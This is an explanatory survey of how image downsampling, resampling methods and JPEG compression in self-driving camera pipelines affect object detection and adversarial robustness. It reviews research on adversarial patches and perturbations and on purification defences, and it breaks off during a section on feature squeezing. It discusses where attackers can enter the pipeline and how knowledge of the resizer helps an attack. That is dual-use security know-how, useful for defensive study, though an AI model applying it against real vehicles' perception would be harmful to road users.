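# Image Downsampling and Compression in Self-Driving Perception: Effects on Object Detection and Adversarial Robustness

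## From camera to detector: where the image is shrunk and compressed

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance find other road users largely by running neural networks on camera images. One such network, an object detector, takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Modern car cameras produce many more pixels than most detectors accept, so engineers preprocess the images first. This usually includes downsampling, which reduces the number of pixels, and sometimes lossy compression, which stores the image in fewer bits by permanently discarding some information.

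Downsampling and compression save computing time, bandwidth and disk space, but their drawbacks are less clear. A distant pedestrian may shrink to a handful of pixels, and the detector may then miss them. Adversarial attacks use images or physical objects designed to make a model err, and many rely on fine pixel patterns that downsampling and compression disturb. Some researchers therefore treat the two operations as a defence that needs little computation. Others argue that this defence fails once the attacker expects it, or that resizing gives attackers a new opening. Who is right depends a good deal on where in the chain the attack enters, so it helps to follow a single frame from the lens to the detector.

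### From the sensor to the network

An image sensor measures one colour per pixel. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter, usually in a repeating two-by-two Bayer pattern, and an image signal processor (ISP) turns this mosaic into a colour picture. The ISP is dedicated hardware inside the sensor, on its own chip or in the car's main processor. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) describes the ISP's processing blocks and how each can degrade the image. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from its neighbours, and it can leave staircase edges, or false colours where the scene has a fine pattern. Denoising removes some real texture along with the grain. Sharpening can put halos around strong edges. Overexposed highlights hold no detail that later steps can recover.

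These steps discard some information before the frame is resized. Several exist to please human viewers, and Yahiaoui and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Valeo, argue that some may be useless or even harmful for computer vision. They review an earlier experiment that switched off ISP stages and found that, for all but one of the vision applications tested, only demosaicing and gamma compression (which gives dark tones a larger share of the available brightness levels) had a significant effect on accuracy. They are not fully persuaded by this result, because the applications were designed for images that had already been through an ISP.

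The image then has to travel over the car's network. *The data conundrum*, a paper in the University of Warwick's repository, puts the output of a car's perception sensors at 3 to 40 gigabits per second, a rate that present in-car networks struggle to carry. TIER IV's *C1 Camera Technical Reference Manual* describes an automotive camera with 1920×1280 pixels and up to 30 frames a second, which at 24 bits a pixel comes to about 1.8 gigabits per second. That camera has its own high-speed serial link, but such wiring adds cost and weight, and *The data conundrum* argues for compressing the video at or near each sensor instead. Lossless compression would preserve every bit, but the entropy of the data limits how small the file can get, and it may still be too large for the network, which is why lossy compression is used.

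Resizing usually comes last and is done to save computing time. The amount of computation in a convolutional network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so halving an image's width and height cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter.

Images are also compressed to save storage, which matters more for training data than for the live car. Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) published 100,000 annotated frames of 3848×2168 pixels in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, taken from the cars of the driving-software company Zenseact. Uncompressed, each frame takes 25 megabytes and the whole set about 2.5 terabytes. The researchers pass the raw data through a production-grade ISP and save the result as JPEG files for easier download, but they also offer lossless copies.

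### openpilot and some research systems

comma.ai sells a windscreen-mounted driver-assistance device and publishes the code of its software, openpilot, so outsiders can follow a frame through it almost pixel by pixel. openpilot's network predicts a path for the car, along with lane lines and the vehicle ahead, and does not draw boxes around every object. Its preprocessing is typical all the same. (Sizes here give the width first.)

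According to ai-hpc's unofficial guide to the source code, the road camera produces frames of 1928×1208 pixels with one sensor and 1344×760 with another. *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which general-purpose AI models steered a Toyota Corolla through the company's comma four device, also gives 1344×760. The sensor and processor share a case, so frames don't have to be shrunk or compressed for a long cable. The ISP writes each frame into shared memory, and the driving network's program reads it from there.

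The frame is in YUV format, which separates brightness (Y) from colour (U and V). In the common 4:2:0 variant, each pixel has its own brightness value, while each two-by-two square of pixels shares one pair of colour values. This variant takes 1.5 bytes per pixel, half of what red, green and blue values need. D-Robotics' *Common Image Format*, a guide for developers of embedded systems, describes it as the usual input on such hardware.

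The software then warps the frame because every owner mounts the device at a slightly different angle, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in their analysis of the system, *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*. It estimates that angle and transforms the frame into the one that a standard "virtual camera" would have taken. This removes most of the periphery and leaves an image of 512×256 pixels. The software repacks this image, without losing any data, as six planes of 256×128: four for brightness, each holding every second pixel in both directions, and one for each of the two colour values. Chen and colleagues call the format YUV-422, but 4:2:2 would need eight planes, whereas 4:2:0 needs six. In the version they studied, the network received two consecutive frames at once, making twelve planes.

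Their reimplementation of the network also takes 256×128 planes, but it produces them by shrinking an ordinary colour image to that size, so it has only a quarter of openpilot's brightness samples per frame. Two systems with near-identical tensor shapes can therefore differ by a factor of two in linear sharpness, and a paper's stated input size is not enough to determine how much detail the network receives.

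Lossy compression reaches openpilot through its training data. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the device records each camera stream with the video codec HEVC and uploads its driving data by default, and comma.ai trains new models on these uploads. By this account, the live network works on uncompressed frames, but much of its training data has been compressed. Training can also involve further shrinking. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that comma.ai built by training a network to generate driving video. The recordings for it are reduced to 256×128, then passed through a neural encoder that shrinks each side by another factor of eight. When the loss from that encoder was measured with a separate motion-estimating network, the error in forward speed rose from 0.46 to 0.59 metres per second, while the error in lane-line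 position hardly changed.

Research planners use images of similar size. *World4Drive* (2025) uses six surround views of 640×360 on one benchmark. On another, it stitches three front views together and resizes the strip to 1024×256, which leaves each camera about 340 pixels of width if they share it equally. *MORE* (October 2026) uses the same strip size. A Zenseact frame has about 32 times as many pixels as that strip. NVIDIA's *sparsedrive* page lists six images of 704×256. For general-purpose detection, Roboflow's *training resolutions by model type* gives defaults of 384, 512 and 576 pixels square for RF-DETR Nano, Small and Medium.

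### How many pixels a pedestrian gets

The pinhole camera model turns such figures into something one can picture. Light from the top and the bottom of an object crosses at the lens, and the two triangles on either side of it are similar, so

$$h_{\text{pixels}} = f \cdot \frac{H}{Z}$$

where *H* is the height of the object, *Z* its distance and *f* the focal length expressed in pixels. For a picture *W* pixels wide with a horizontal field of view θ, the focal length is

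$$f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

A camera with an image 3840 pixels wide and a 60° horizontal field of view has a focal length *f* of about 3,325 pixels (1920 / tan 30°). A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 100 metres is then about 57 pixels tall (3,325 × 1.7 / 100). Resizing divides the focal length by the same factor as the width, so the pedestrian is about 19 pixels tall in an image 1280 pixels wide and 9 in one 640 pixels wide. Cropping leaves the focal length unchanged but cuts off the edges of the view.

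The same sum works for openpilot, whose code states the focal lengths of its virtual cameras.

| Picture | Focal length (pixels) | Pedestrian at 50 m (pixels) | Pedestrian at 100 m (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example camera, 3840 wide | 3,325 | 113 | 57 |
| Example, resized to 1280 | 1,108 | 38 | 19 |
| Example, resized to 640 | 554 | 19 | 9 |
| openpilot road camera, 1928×1208 | 2,648 | 90 | 45 |
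| openpilot road camera, 1344×760 | 1,142 | 39 | 19 |
| openpilot network input, narrow view, 512×256 | 910 | 31 | 15 |
| openpilot network input, wide view, 512×256 | 455 | 15 | 8 |

The warp to the narrow view shrinks distant objects almost threefold with the 1928-pixel sensor and by only a fifth with the 1344-pixel one. The network receives images of the same size from both sensors, but those from the 1928-pixel sensor have been downsampled much more.

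The pinhole model fails for strongly curved lenses. Facebook Research's *camera intrinsic models*, the guide to the cameras in its Aria glasses, uses more complex formulas for fisheye lenses. The Zenseact camera has a fisheye lens with a 120° field of view. Assuming the lens spreads that angle evenly across the image width, the pedestrian at 100 metres would span about 31 pixels. An 8-megapixel camera with a wide view can therefore show a distant person in fewer pixels than a 2-megapixel camera with a narrow view.

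*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) includes a visual version of the table, showing frames from a driving simulator at 960×600 and at lower resolutions. As the resolution drops, a red traffic light becomes almost indistinguishable and a pedestrian becomes harder to pick out.

### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resampling

Downsampled images of the same size can differ in quality, depending on how the software computes each pixel. When an image is reduced from 3840 to 640 pixels in width, with the height in proportion, each new pixel replaces a 6×6 square of 36 old ones.

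Nearest-neighbour resampling copies the old pixel closest to the centre of that square and ignores the other 35. Bilinear resampling reads the four old pixels around the exact sampling point and weights them by closeness. If the point lies a fraction *a* of the way from the left column to the right and *b* of the way from the upper row to the lower, the new value is

$$(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00} + a(1-b)\,p_{10} + (1-a)b\,p_{01} + ab\,p_{11}$$

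Bilinear resampling works well for enlarging a picture or changing its size slightly, but when shrinking by a factor of six it uses only four of every 36 pixels. At a factor of exactly three, the sampling point lands on the middle of an old pixel, so *a* and *b* are zero and the result matches nearest-neighbour resampling. Area resampling averages all the old pixels that each new one replaces.

A lamp post one pixel wide has a one-in-six chance of falling in a column that nearest-neighbour resampling reads. If it does, it appears at full contrast; otherwise it vanishes. Bilinear resampling gives it a one-in-three chance of appearing, at half contrast, and area resampling always shows it, at a sixth of its contrast. Averaged over all positions, the post's contrast is the same with all three methods. But with nearest-neighbour and bilinear resampling, whether the post appears depends on its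 exact position, so in a video it flickers in and out as the car moves.

Regular patterns fare worse under nearest-neighbour reduction. If railings repeat every seven pixels and the reduction keeps only every sixth pixel, the railings in the smaller image also repeat every seven pixels. Each new pixel spans six old ones, so the pattern looks six times as coarse as it really is. This effect, in which fine detail appears as coarse detail, is called aliasing. Averaging over the whole square of original pixels, a form of anti-aliasing, largely suppresses it.

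Resizing functions with the same name can do either of these. Pillow, a common image library for Python, widens its bilinear filter when it shrinks a picture, so that all the old pixels contribute to the result. The standard bilinear mode of OpenCV, another common library, uses only four old pixels for each new one. Two experiments described as using "bilinear resizing" may therefore have given their detectors noticeably different pictures. The choice also affects security, because an image-scaling attack alters the few pixels that a resizer uses.

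### JPEG, step by step

JPEG compresses each image separately. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour-difference values. Most encoders then permanently discard some colour information by keeping only one pair of colour-difference values for each two-by-two block of pixels, since the human eye resolves colour less finely than brightness.

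The encoder next cuts each plane into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 so that they centre on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform rewrites the 64 values *f(x, y)* of a block as 64 coefficients:

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} f(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with *C*(0) = 1/√2 and *C* = 1 otherwise. *F*(0,0) is eight times the average of the block. The other coefficients measure how much of each ripple pattern the block contains, from broad shading at low *u* and *v* to pixel-by-pixel alternation at 7. Apart from small arithmetic errors this step is reversible.

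The main loss occurs in quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry in an 8×8 table and rounds to the nearest whole number; the decoder later multiplies by the same entry. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the entry is 16 for the block average and 99 for the finest detail. An average coefficient of 37 becomes 37/16 = 2.3, rounds to 2 and is decoded as 32. A finest-detail coefficient of 40 becomes 0.4, rounds to 0 and is decoded as 0. In an ordinary block, most of the fine-detail coefficients become zeros, which a lossless coder packs into very little space. The quality setting scales the table. In the widely used libjpeg software, quality 50 leaves the table unchanged, quality 90 cuts the entries to about a fifth, and quality 10 makes them five times as large, capped at 255.

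*The data conundrum* shows part of a street scene at full quality and after the strongest compression tested, which reduced the data to 2% of their original size. In the compressed version, a distant traffic light has disappeared, brake lights are dimmer, the letter on a parking sign is distorted, and the edges of the compression blocks are visible.

The order of shrinking and compression also matters. At full width, the 57-pixel pedestrian spans about seven compression blocks from head to foot. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide before compressing it leaves the pedestrian nine pixels tall, little more than one block, so a few rounded coefficients have to encode the whole person.

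Video codecs such as H.264 and HEVC also predict most frames from neighbouring ones and store only the motion and the remaining differences. This saves far more space but, as Raspberry Pi notes in its guide to H.264, adds delay when the encoder has to wait for future frames. Motion JPEG avoids that wait by coding each frame separately, and *The data conundrum* uses it for that reason.

### Scoring detectors and attacks

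Evaluators judge a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure overlap as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A prediction usually counts as correct when this value exceeds 0.5. The same error in pixels reduces the overlap more for small objects. If a box 57 pixels tall sits three pixels too low, the overlap is 54/60, or 0.9. For a box nine pixels tall, the same error gives 6/12, or 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold.

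Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the minimum confidence a prediction needs to count. To calculate average precision (AP) without choosing a single minimum, evaluators rank all predictions for a class by confidence, compute precision and recall at each step down the list, and take the area under the precision-recall curve. If a scene has two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, of which the first and third in the ranking are correct, precision is 1 when recall reaches 0.5 and 2/3 when recall reaches 1. AP is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The mean AP over all classes is mAP, and AP50 is AP at the 0.5 overlap limit.

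An adversarial perturbation is a small change to many pixels. The attacker looks for a pattern δ that maximizes the model's error without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε, often too little for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that can use any colours but is confined to one area. The attacker sticks it on or near an object so that the detector misses or misreads that object.

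Researchers score attacks in two ways. One is the drop in mAP. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, placed patches on objects in everyday photographs and ran the detector YOLOv5 over them. Its mAP was 58.9% with plain grey patches and 23.6% with their adversarial ones. The grey patches are a necessary control, because any patch hides part of the object under it. (Their overlap limit was 0.45, so the figures do not compare directly with AP50.)

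The other is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images or frames on which the attack achieves its aim. Resizing makes this rate harder to interpret because a detector also misses small objects when there is no attack. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 frames of a stop sign. At full resolution, it finds the sign in 90 frames without an adversarial patch and in 30 with one. After downsampling, it finds the sign in 50 frames without the patch and in 20 with it. Counted over all frames, the ASR rises from 70% to 80% after downsampling. Counted only over frames in which the detector found the clean sign, it falls from 67% to 60%, assuming the detector finds no patched sign that it missed when clean. Downsampling can therefore appear to either strengthen or weaken the attack, so the reader has to check which denominator a study used.

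### Where the attacker stands

Zhu and colleagues write a detector as a chain of three functions, *f* = *h* ∘ *g* ∘ *S*. The preprocessing step *S* resizes, normalises and pads the image, *g* extracts features, and *h* produces the bounding boxes. An attack can enter this chain in front of the camera, between the camera and *S*, or after *S*.

An attacker can also alter the scene without tampering with the car. The detector's output is then *h*(*g*(*S*(*A*(*x*, *p*, τ)))), where *A* places the patch *p* in the scene *x* under physical conditions τ such as distance, angle and light. The attacker needs only a printer and somewhere to put the patch. But the pattern has to pass through the lens, the ISP, any compression and the resizing, and the attacker cannot know how it will line up with the pixel grid. With the 60° camera described above, a patch half a metre wide at 50 metres is 33 pixels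 across in the original frame and five or six after the frame is resized to 640 pixels wide, so detail too fine for those few pixels does not reach the network.

An attacker who alters the digital frame before preprocessing produces *h*(*g*(*S*(*x* + δ))). This requires access to the camera link, the recorder or the stored files. The attacker can set every full-resolution pixel exactly, but *S* still acts on the change. Sixfold nearest-neighbour reduction in each dimension would discard 35 of every 36 altered pixels. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who does not know about the resizing, but one who does can concentrate on the pixels that survive.

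If an attacker adds the perturbation δ after preprocessing, the formula becomes *h*(*g*(*S*(*x*) + δ)). This requires write access to the driving computer's memory, and an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Resizing or compression in *S* cannot remove δ, because δ is added afterward. The same is true when researchers perturb benchmark images after resizing them, so those experiments cannot measure how well resizing defends against attacks.

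A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and an adaptive attacker also accounts for the defence, including preprocessing. Either kind can attack from any of the three positions.

Published experiments sometimes mix the positions. The equation in Zhu and colleagues places the patch before *S*, but they optimise their patches on pictures already resized to 416×416 and imitate real scenes with random cropping, rotation and colour shifts. Their training omits the large reduction in resolution from a multi-megapixel road camera. They then print the patches and photograph them indoors and outdoors, which puts a real lens and sensor back in the path.

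## The view that shrinking and compressing remove attacks

Purification means processing an input to remove an attack before it reaches the model. Resizing and compression are appealing ways to do this in a car because many driving systems already perform them and neither requires changing the detector. If an attack lies in the fine detail that they discard, they remove it with almost no extra computation.

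### What JPEG's rounding does to a perturbation

In an 8×8 block of plain mid-grey, all 64 JPEG coefficients are zero. An attacker might add a checkerboard to it by raising one pixel by 4 grey levels (on a scale of 0 to 255), lowering the next by 4, and so on. The cosine transform turns this pattern into one large coefficient of about 26, for the finest detail, and 15 smaller ones, all below 10. At quality 50, JPEG divides the largest coefficient by 99 and rounds the result to zero. The smaller coefficients also round to zero, so the decoder returns plain grey, without the attacker's pattern.

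If the attacker instead brightens every pixel of the block by 4, no pixel changes by more than before, but the whole change falls in the first coefficient, which represents the block average. That coefficient rises by 32, which is exactly two quantization steps of 16, so the change survives rounding intact.

| Pattern added to the grey block | Coefficient before rounding | After quality 50 | After quality 75 |
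|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of ±4 | 26 | 0 (step 99) | 50 (step 50) |
| Uniform shift of 4 | 32 | 32 (step 16) | 32 (step 8) |

Quality 75 halves the quantization steps. The checkerboard's coefficient is now just over half a step, so it rounds up to a full step and is decoded as 50, nearly double its original value. Pixels in the middle of the decoded block swing by about 12 grey levels instead of 4. Mild compression can therefore strengthen a perturbation that stronger compression would have erased.

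Coefficients in real photographs are rarely zero, so rounding does not always remove an attack. Suppose the clean value is 40 and the step is 99. The clean value rounds to 0, but an attack that adds 26 raises it to 66, which rounds to 99. The change has grown from 26 to 99. A clean value of 10 would rise only to 36, which still rounds to 0, so the attack would disappear. If clean values are spread evenly across a step, the attack pushes about 26 in every 99 of them up to the next multiple of 99, and the average change is still 26. Rounding then turns a faint, regular pattern into rarer, larger errors. It reliably removes an attack only where the clean values cluster near zero, as the fine-detail coefficients do in smooth areas such as sky or road surface.

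Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, worked out when rounding is certain to succeed. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no coefficient can change by more than 8ε. A step larger than 16ε therefore rounds the change away, provided the clean coefficient was already a multiple of the step. To meet that proviso they compress twice with the same steps, first at the sensor, before the attacker can touch the image, and again in front of the network. For a perturbation of 4 grey levels the step has to exceed 64. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, only 25 of the 64 entries do, and all of them belong to finer detail. (The trick can't work on a printed patch, which is already in the scene when the sensor compresses it for the first time.)

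### What averaging does

If an attacker's ±4 changes were independent from pixel to pixel, sixfold area downsampling would mostly cancel them, leaving a typical error of 4/√36, or about 0.7. A checkerboard would cancel completely, but a pattern constant over each 6×6 square would keep its full strength of 4.

Shrinking an image reduces noise by averaging pixels, so the reduction depends heavily on the resampling method. Bilinear resampling without anti-aliasing averages at most four pixels, which reduces independent noise from 4 to only about 2. Nearest-neighbour resampling does no averaging and leaves the noise at 4, even when a system shrinks its frames sixfold.

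JPEG and area averaging both remove fine patterns and preserve the coarse ones that the network needs to recognise objects. How well they remove attacks therefore depends on how much of an attack's energy is in high frequencies, and researchers disagree about how much is. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) argues that attackers tend to add high-frequency detail because they don't try to imitate the spectrum of a natural image. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel, 2018) also attributes the accuracy recovered in its experiments to the suppression of high frequencies. But Liu and colleagues measured the coefficients of one common kind of perturbation and found it spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. If that is typical, standard JPEG removes the finer part of an attack but leaves much of the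 coarser part.

### Do fewer pixels make a network harder to fool?

A more general argument for shrinking, which doesn't depend on the pattern, is that the attacker can adjust every pixel, so a smaller image leaves fewer to adjust. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from this idea that input spaces are often unnecessarily large and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities.

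A linear model shows how the effect could grow. Let the model's score be the sum of *d* pixel values, each multiplied by a weight *w*. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε chooses the sign that hurts most at each one, and moves the score by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Networks normally start training with weights of around 1/√*d*, so that the score doesn't grow with the size of the input. The sum is then about ε√*d*. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) derived this square-root growth for a wide range of untrained networks and found that ordinary training did not remove it. By this rule, shrinking an image sixfold in each direction, which leaves one pixel in 36, would cut the network's vulnerability to about a sixth.

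Shafahi, Huang and colleagues objected in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019) that the number of pixels is the wrong measure of vulnerability to attack. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger picture, so the extra pixels need not make classification harder. They enlarged small images of handwritten digits and found that higher resolution did not by itself make the digits easier to attack. Tiny colour photographs with a similar number of pixel values were much more vulnerable.

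Copying each pixel of a small picture into a 6×6 square raises the pixel count 36-fold. A classifier that begins by averaging each square is still exactly as robust as it was on the small picture, since the average of changes no larger than ε is itself no larger than ε. The two results are compatible if Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe how ordinary networks behave and Shafahi and colleagues describe what a good classifier could achieve. The case for shrinking images in driving is then weaker than the square-root rule suggests. Shrinking may help an ordinary network by adding an averaging step that it failed to learn, but the coarse attacks remain, and the pixel count alone gives no reliable estimate of the benefit.

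### The first experiments, 2016 to 2018

Researchers first tested purification on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Most used a few standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, choosing the direction that it calculates will increase the model's error. Its iterative version repeats this in small steps. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

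Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, used the fast gradient sign method to attack the OverFeat network on the validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then saved each attacked picture as a JPEG of quality 75. In one example, the network classified the original picture as an agama lizard with 99% probability. After the attack changed each pixel by a single grey level, the network classified the picture as a rock crab with 93% probability. After compression, the classification returned to agama lizard, with 96% probability.

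| Change per pixel (grey levels) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on the untouched pictures was 58%, so JPEG repaired most of the damage from the weakest attack and little from the strongest. The condition for certain removal roughly explains why. A change of one grey level is certain to be removed where the steps are above 16, as about two-thirds of the standard brightness steps are at quality 75. A change of five requires steps above 80, and no standard brightness step is that large at this quality.

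Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether random noise of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They computed the difference that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled its values at random and added the result to the attacked picture. Accuracy fell to 7%, so JPEG did more than add random noise. They suggest that attacks push pictures away from the set of images that JPEG can produce and that compressing again pulls them back, but they say they don't yet understand why compression works. They resized the pictures before attacking them, so the experiment tests only compression.

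In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression on German traffic signs, in 43 classes and scaled to 48×48 pixels, as well as on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their illustration shows a perturbation causing a stop sign to be classified as a 100 km/h speed limit, and JPEG compression restoring the correct classification. They found that stronger compression reduced the attacks' success rate up to a point, after which the rate rose again. They attributed the rise partly to the damage that JPEG itself does to a picture.

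To get past that limit, they retrained the network on compressed pictures, a step they call vaccination. Nine retrained networks each classified the picture at nine JPEG qualities, and the majority of the 81 votes decided the label. Accuracy rose from 41% to 73% on traffic signs attacked with the fast gradient sign method, and from 68% to 92% on signs attacked with DeepFool. Accuracy on clean signs rose slightly, from 97.8% to 98.6%. These are the best early figures for road images, but the method needs nine networks and 81 classifications per picture, and the attacks targeted only the original network.

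*SHIELD*, the successor to that work, reduced the number of networks to four and compressed each 8×8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. The same group also tested plain JPEG on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ResNet-v2 50. In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the network but did not know that the images would be compressed. The gradient sign attacks changed each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

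| Preprocessing | No attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

These are probably purification's most impressive results. Compression that most people would not notice almost completely undoes the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both have a reputation for strength. They are strong in the sense that they need to change the picture very little. They stop about as soon as the label flips, which leaves the picture just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push it back. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting that demands a wider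 margin, but Das and colleagues left it at zero, as many studies do, because higher values took too much computing. The last two columns are a harder test, in which plain JPEG recovers between about half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) multiplied the perturbations from the same two attacks to make them much larger. Their comparison of the best defences uses an average change of 6% of the image's overall magnitude, compared with 0.25% or less in *SHIELD*. Das and colleagues object that the attacks are designed to make a minimal change, which such scaling violates. That is true, but an attacker doesn't have to keep the change minimal. Much of the disagreement over whether JPEG works is about how large an attack each group considered fair.

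Guo and colleagues applied five transformations to attacked pictures, and cropping and rescaling worked best with an ordinary ResNet-50. They cut 30 random 90×90-pixel crops from each picture, enlarged them to 224×224 and averaged the 30 predictions. This gave the right label for 40 to 60% of the pictures, when the most they could expect was 76%. The result shows that moving and stretching a perturbation weakens it. It does not support downsampling, because the procedure magnified the picture.

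The other leading methods were total variation minimisation, which rebuilds a smooth picture from a random selection of pixels, and image quilting, which reassembles the picture from small pieces of clean photographs. Both worked much better when the network had trained on pictures treated the same way, and JPEG improved too. Guo and colleagues then computed new attacks directly against the retrained networks. JPEG at quality 75 was a weak defence against these attacks, while the networks trained with cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting still classified up to half of the attacked pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues concluded that a good defence should be random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker cannot easily plan around it. JPEG at a fixed quality is not random, and a car's resizer is neither random nor hard to differentiate.

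Aydemir and colleagues tested whether JPEG2000, which uses wavelets and doesn't cut the picture into blocks, defends better than JPEG. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the network Inception v3. Under a fast gradient sign attack of 5 grey levels, accuracy was 22%. The strongest JPEG compression their tools allowed raised it to 48%, and the strongest JPEG2000 compression raised it to 63%. At the same level of distortion, neither codec was consistently better. JPEG2000's advantage seems to be that it can compress a picture more before the picture becomes unrecognisable.

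Liu and colleagues instead redesigned the rounding steps, using a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that carry the most energy in natural images and 30 for the other 49. They tested the network MobileNet on 100 pictures for each of six attacks. Accuracy averaged 3.5% with no defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with the new steps applied once and 91% with the two-pass version. Accuracy on unattacked pictures fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%.

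The jump from 56% to 91% confirms the analysis that rounding removes errors when the clean coefficients already sit on the steps. The best result also depends heavily on when the attacker tampers with the picture. The two-pass figure applies to tampering after a trusted sensor has compressed the picture and before the final compression. Most car cameras are not set up this way, though the paper argues that sensors often have to compress images anyway.

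### A 2026 test on networks for small devices

MobileNet belongs to a family of networks designed for devices with little computing power, such as phones and cameras. These networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel of an image separately and then mix the results. This takes far less arithmetic than an ordinary convolution, which filters all the channels together. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) examined whether purification works on such networks by comparing two of them, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with the conventional ResNet50.

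They took 500 small photographs that all three networks classified correctly, attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and applied six kinds of preprocessing. The resizing defence shrank each photograph to half its width and height, then enlarged it again. The table gives the share of attacked photographs that were again classified correctly at the smallest of four perturbation sizes.

| Preprocessing | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
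|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding colours to 4 bits | 52% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31% | 26% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 29% | 18% | 0.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Median filter, 5×5 | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| Halving the size, then enlarging | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |

At larger perturbations, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9% for every method. The last row gives one of the few direct tests of resizing, which was the worst-performing method on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues conclude that preprocessing alone leaves devices with depthwise-separable networks effectively unprotected.

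The warning against trusting the older figures is fair, but the claim that the network's design causes the failure is much less secure. The three networks differ in many ways besides their convolutions, and the study did not test its hypothesis that separable filters line up the attack more closely with the network's decision boundaries. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had already used MobileNet for their ImageNet experiments, so the study was not the first of its kind, despite its claim to be. Their results lend the warning some support, since JPEG at quality 90 rescued only 5% of MobileNet's pictures from the fast gradient sign method, and 4-bit colour did no better.

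The figures for EfficientNetB0 look like the result of a fault in the experiment. Mukta and colleagues compare clean and attacked pictures using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that rises as two pictures become more alike. For this network it is 4.56 decibels whatever the size of the attack, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 150 grey levels out of 255, enough to destroy the content of most pictures. They attribute the value to the way the network scales its input and exclude it from their comparison of image quality. But if the network received pictures that damaged, the attack would succeed every time and no preprocessing could undo it, which is close to what they found. The near-zero column can't support conclusions about architecture until someone rules this out.

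The ResNet50 column is also puzzling. The smallest perturbation is an eighth of a grey level on the paper's scale, which is less than an ordinary 8-bit picture can store. The reported PSNR suggests that the real change was still under one level, yet JPEG at quality 50 restored only 22% of the pictures. In *SHIELD*, the same quality recovered more than half of the accuracy that a closely related network had lost to changes of up to 4 grey levels. Differences in software and test pictures may account for this. Recovery rates vary too much between experiments to be applied to a car's detector without a new test.

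### Detecting an attack by its fragility

Even if preprocessing fails to restore the right answer, it might expose the attack. This is the idea behind feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues. They run the network twice, on the original picture and on a "squeezed" copy with less detail, and compare the two sets of class probabilities. One common way is to add up the differences over all classes:

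$$\delta = \sum_{c} \left| p_c(x) - p_c(d(x)) \right|$$

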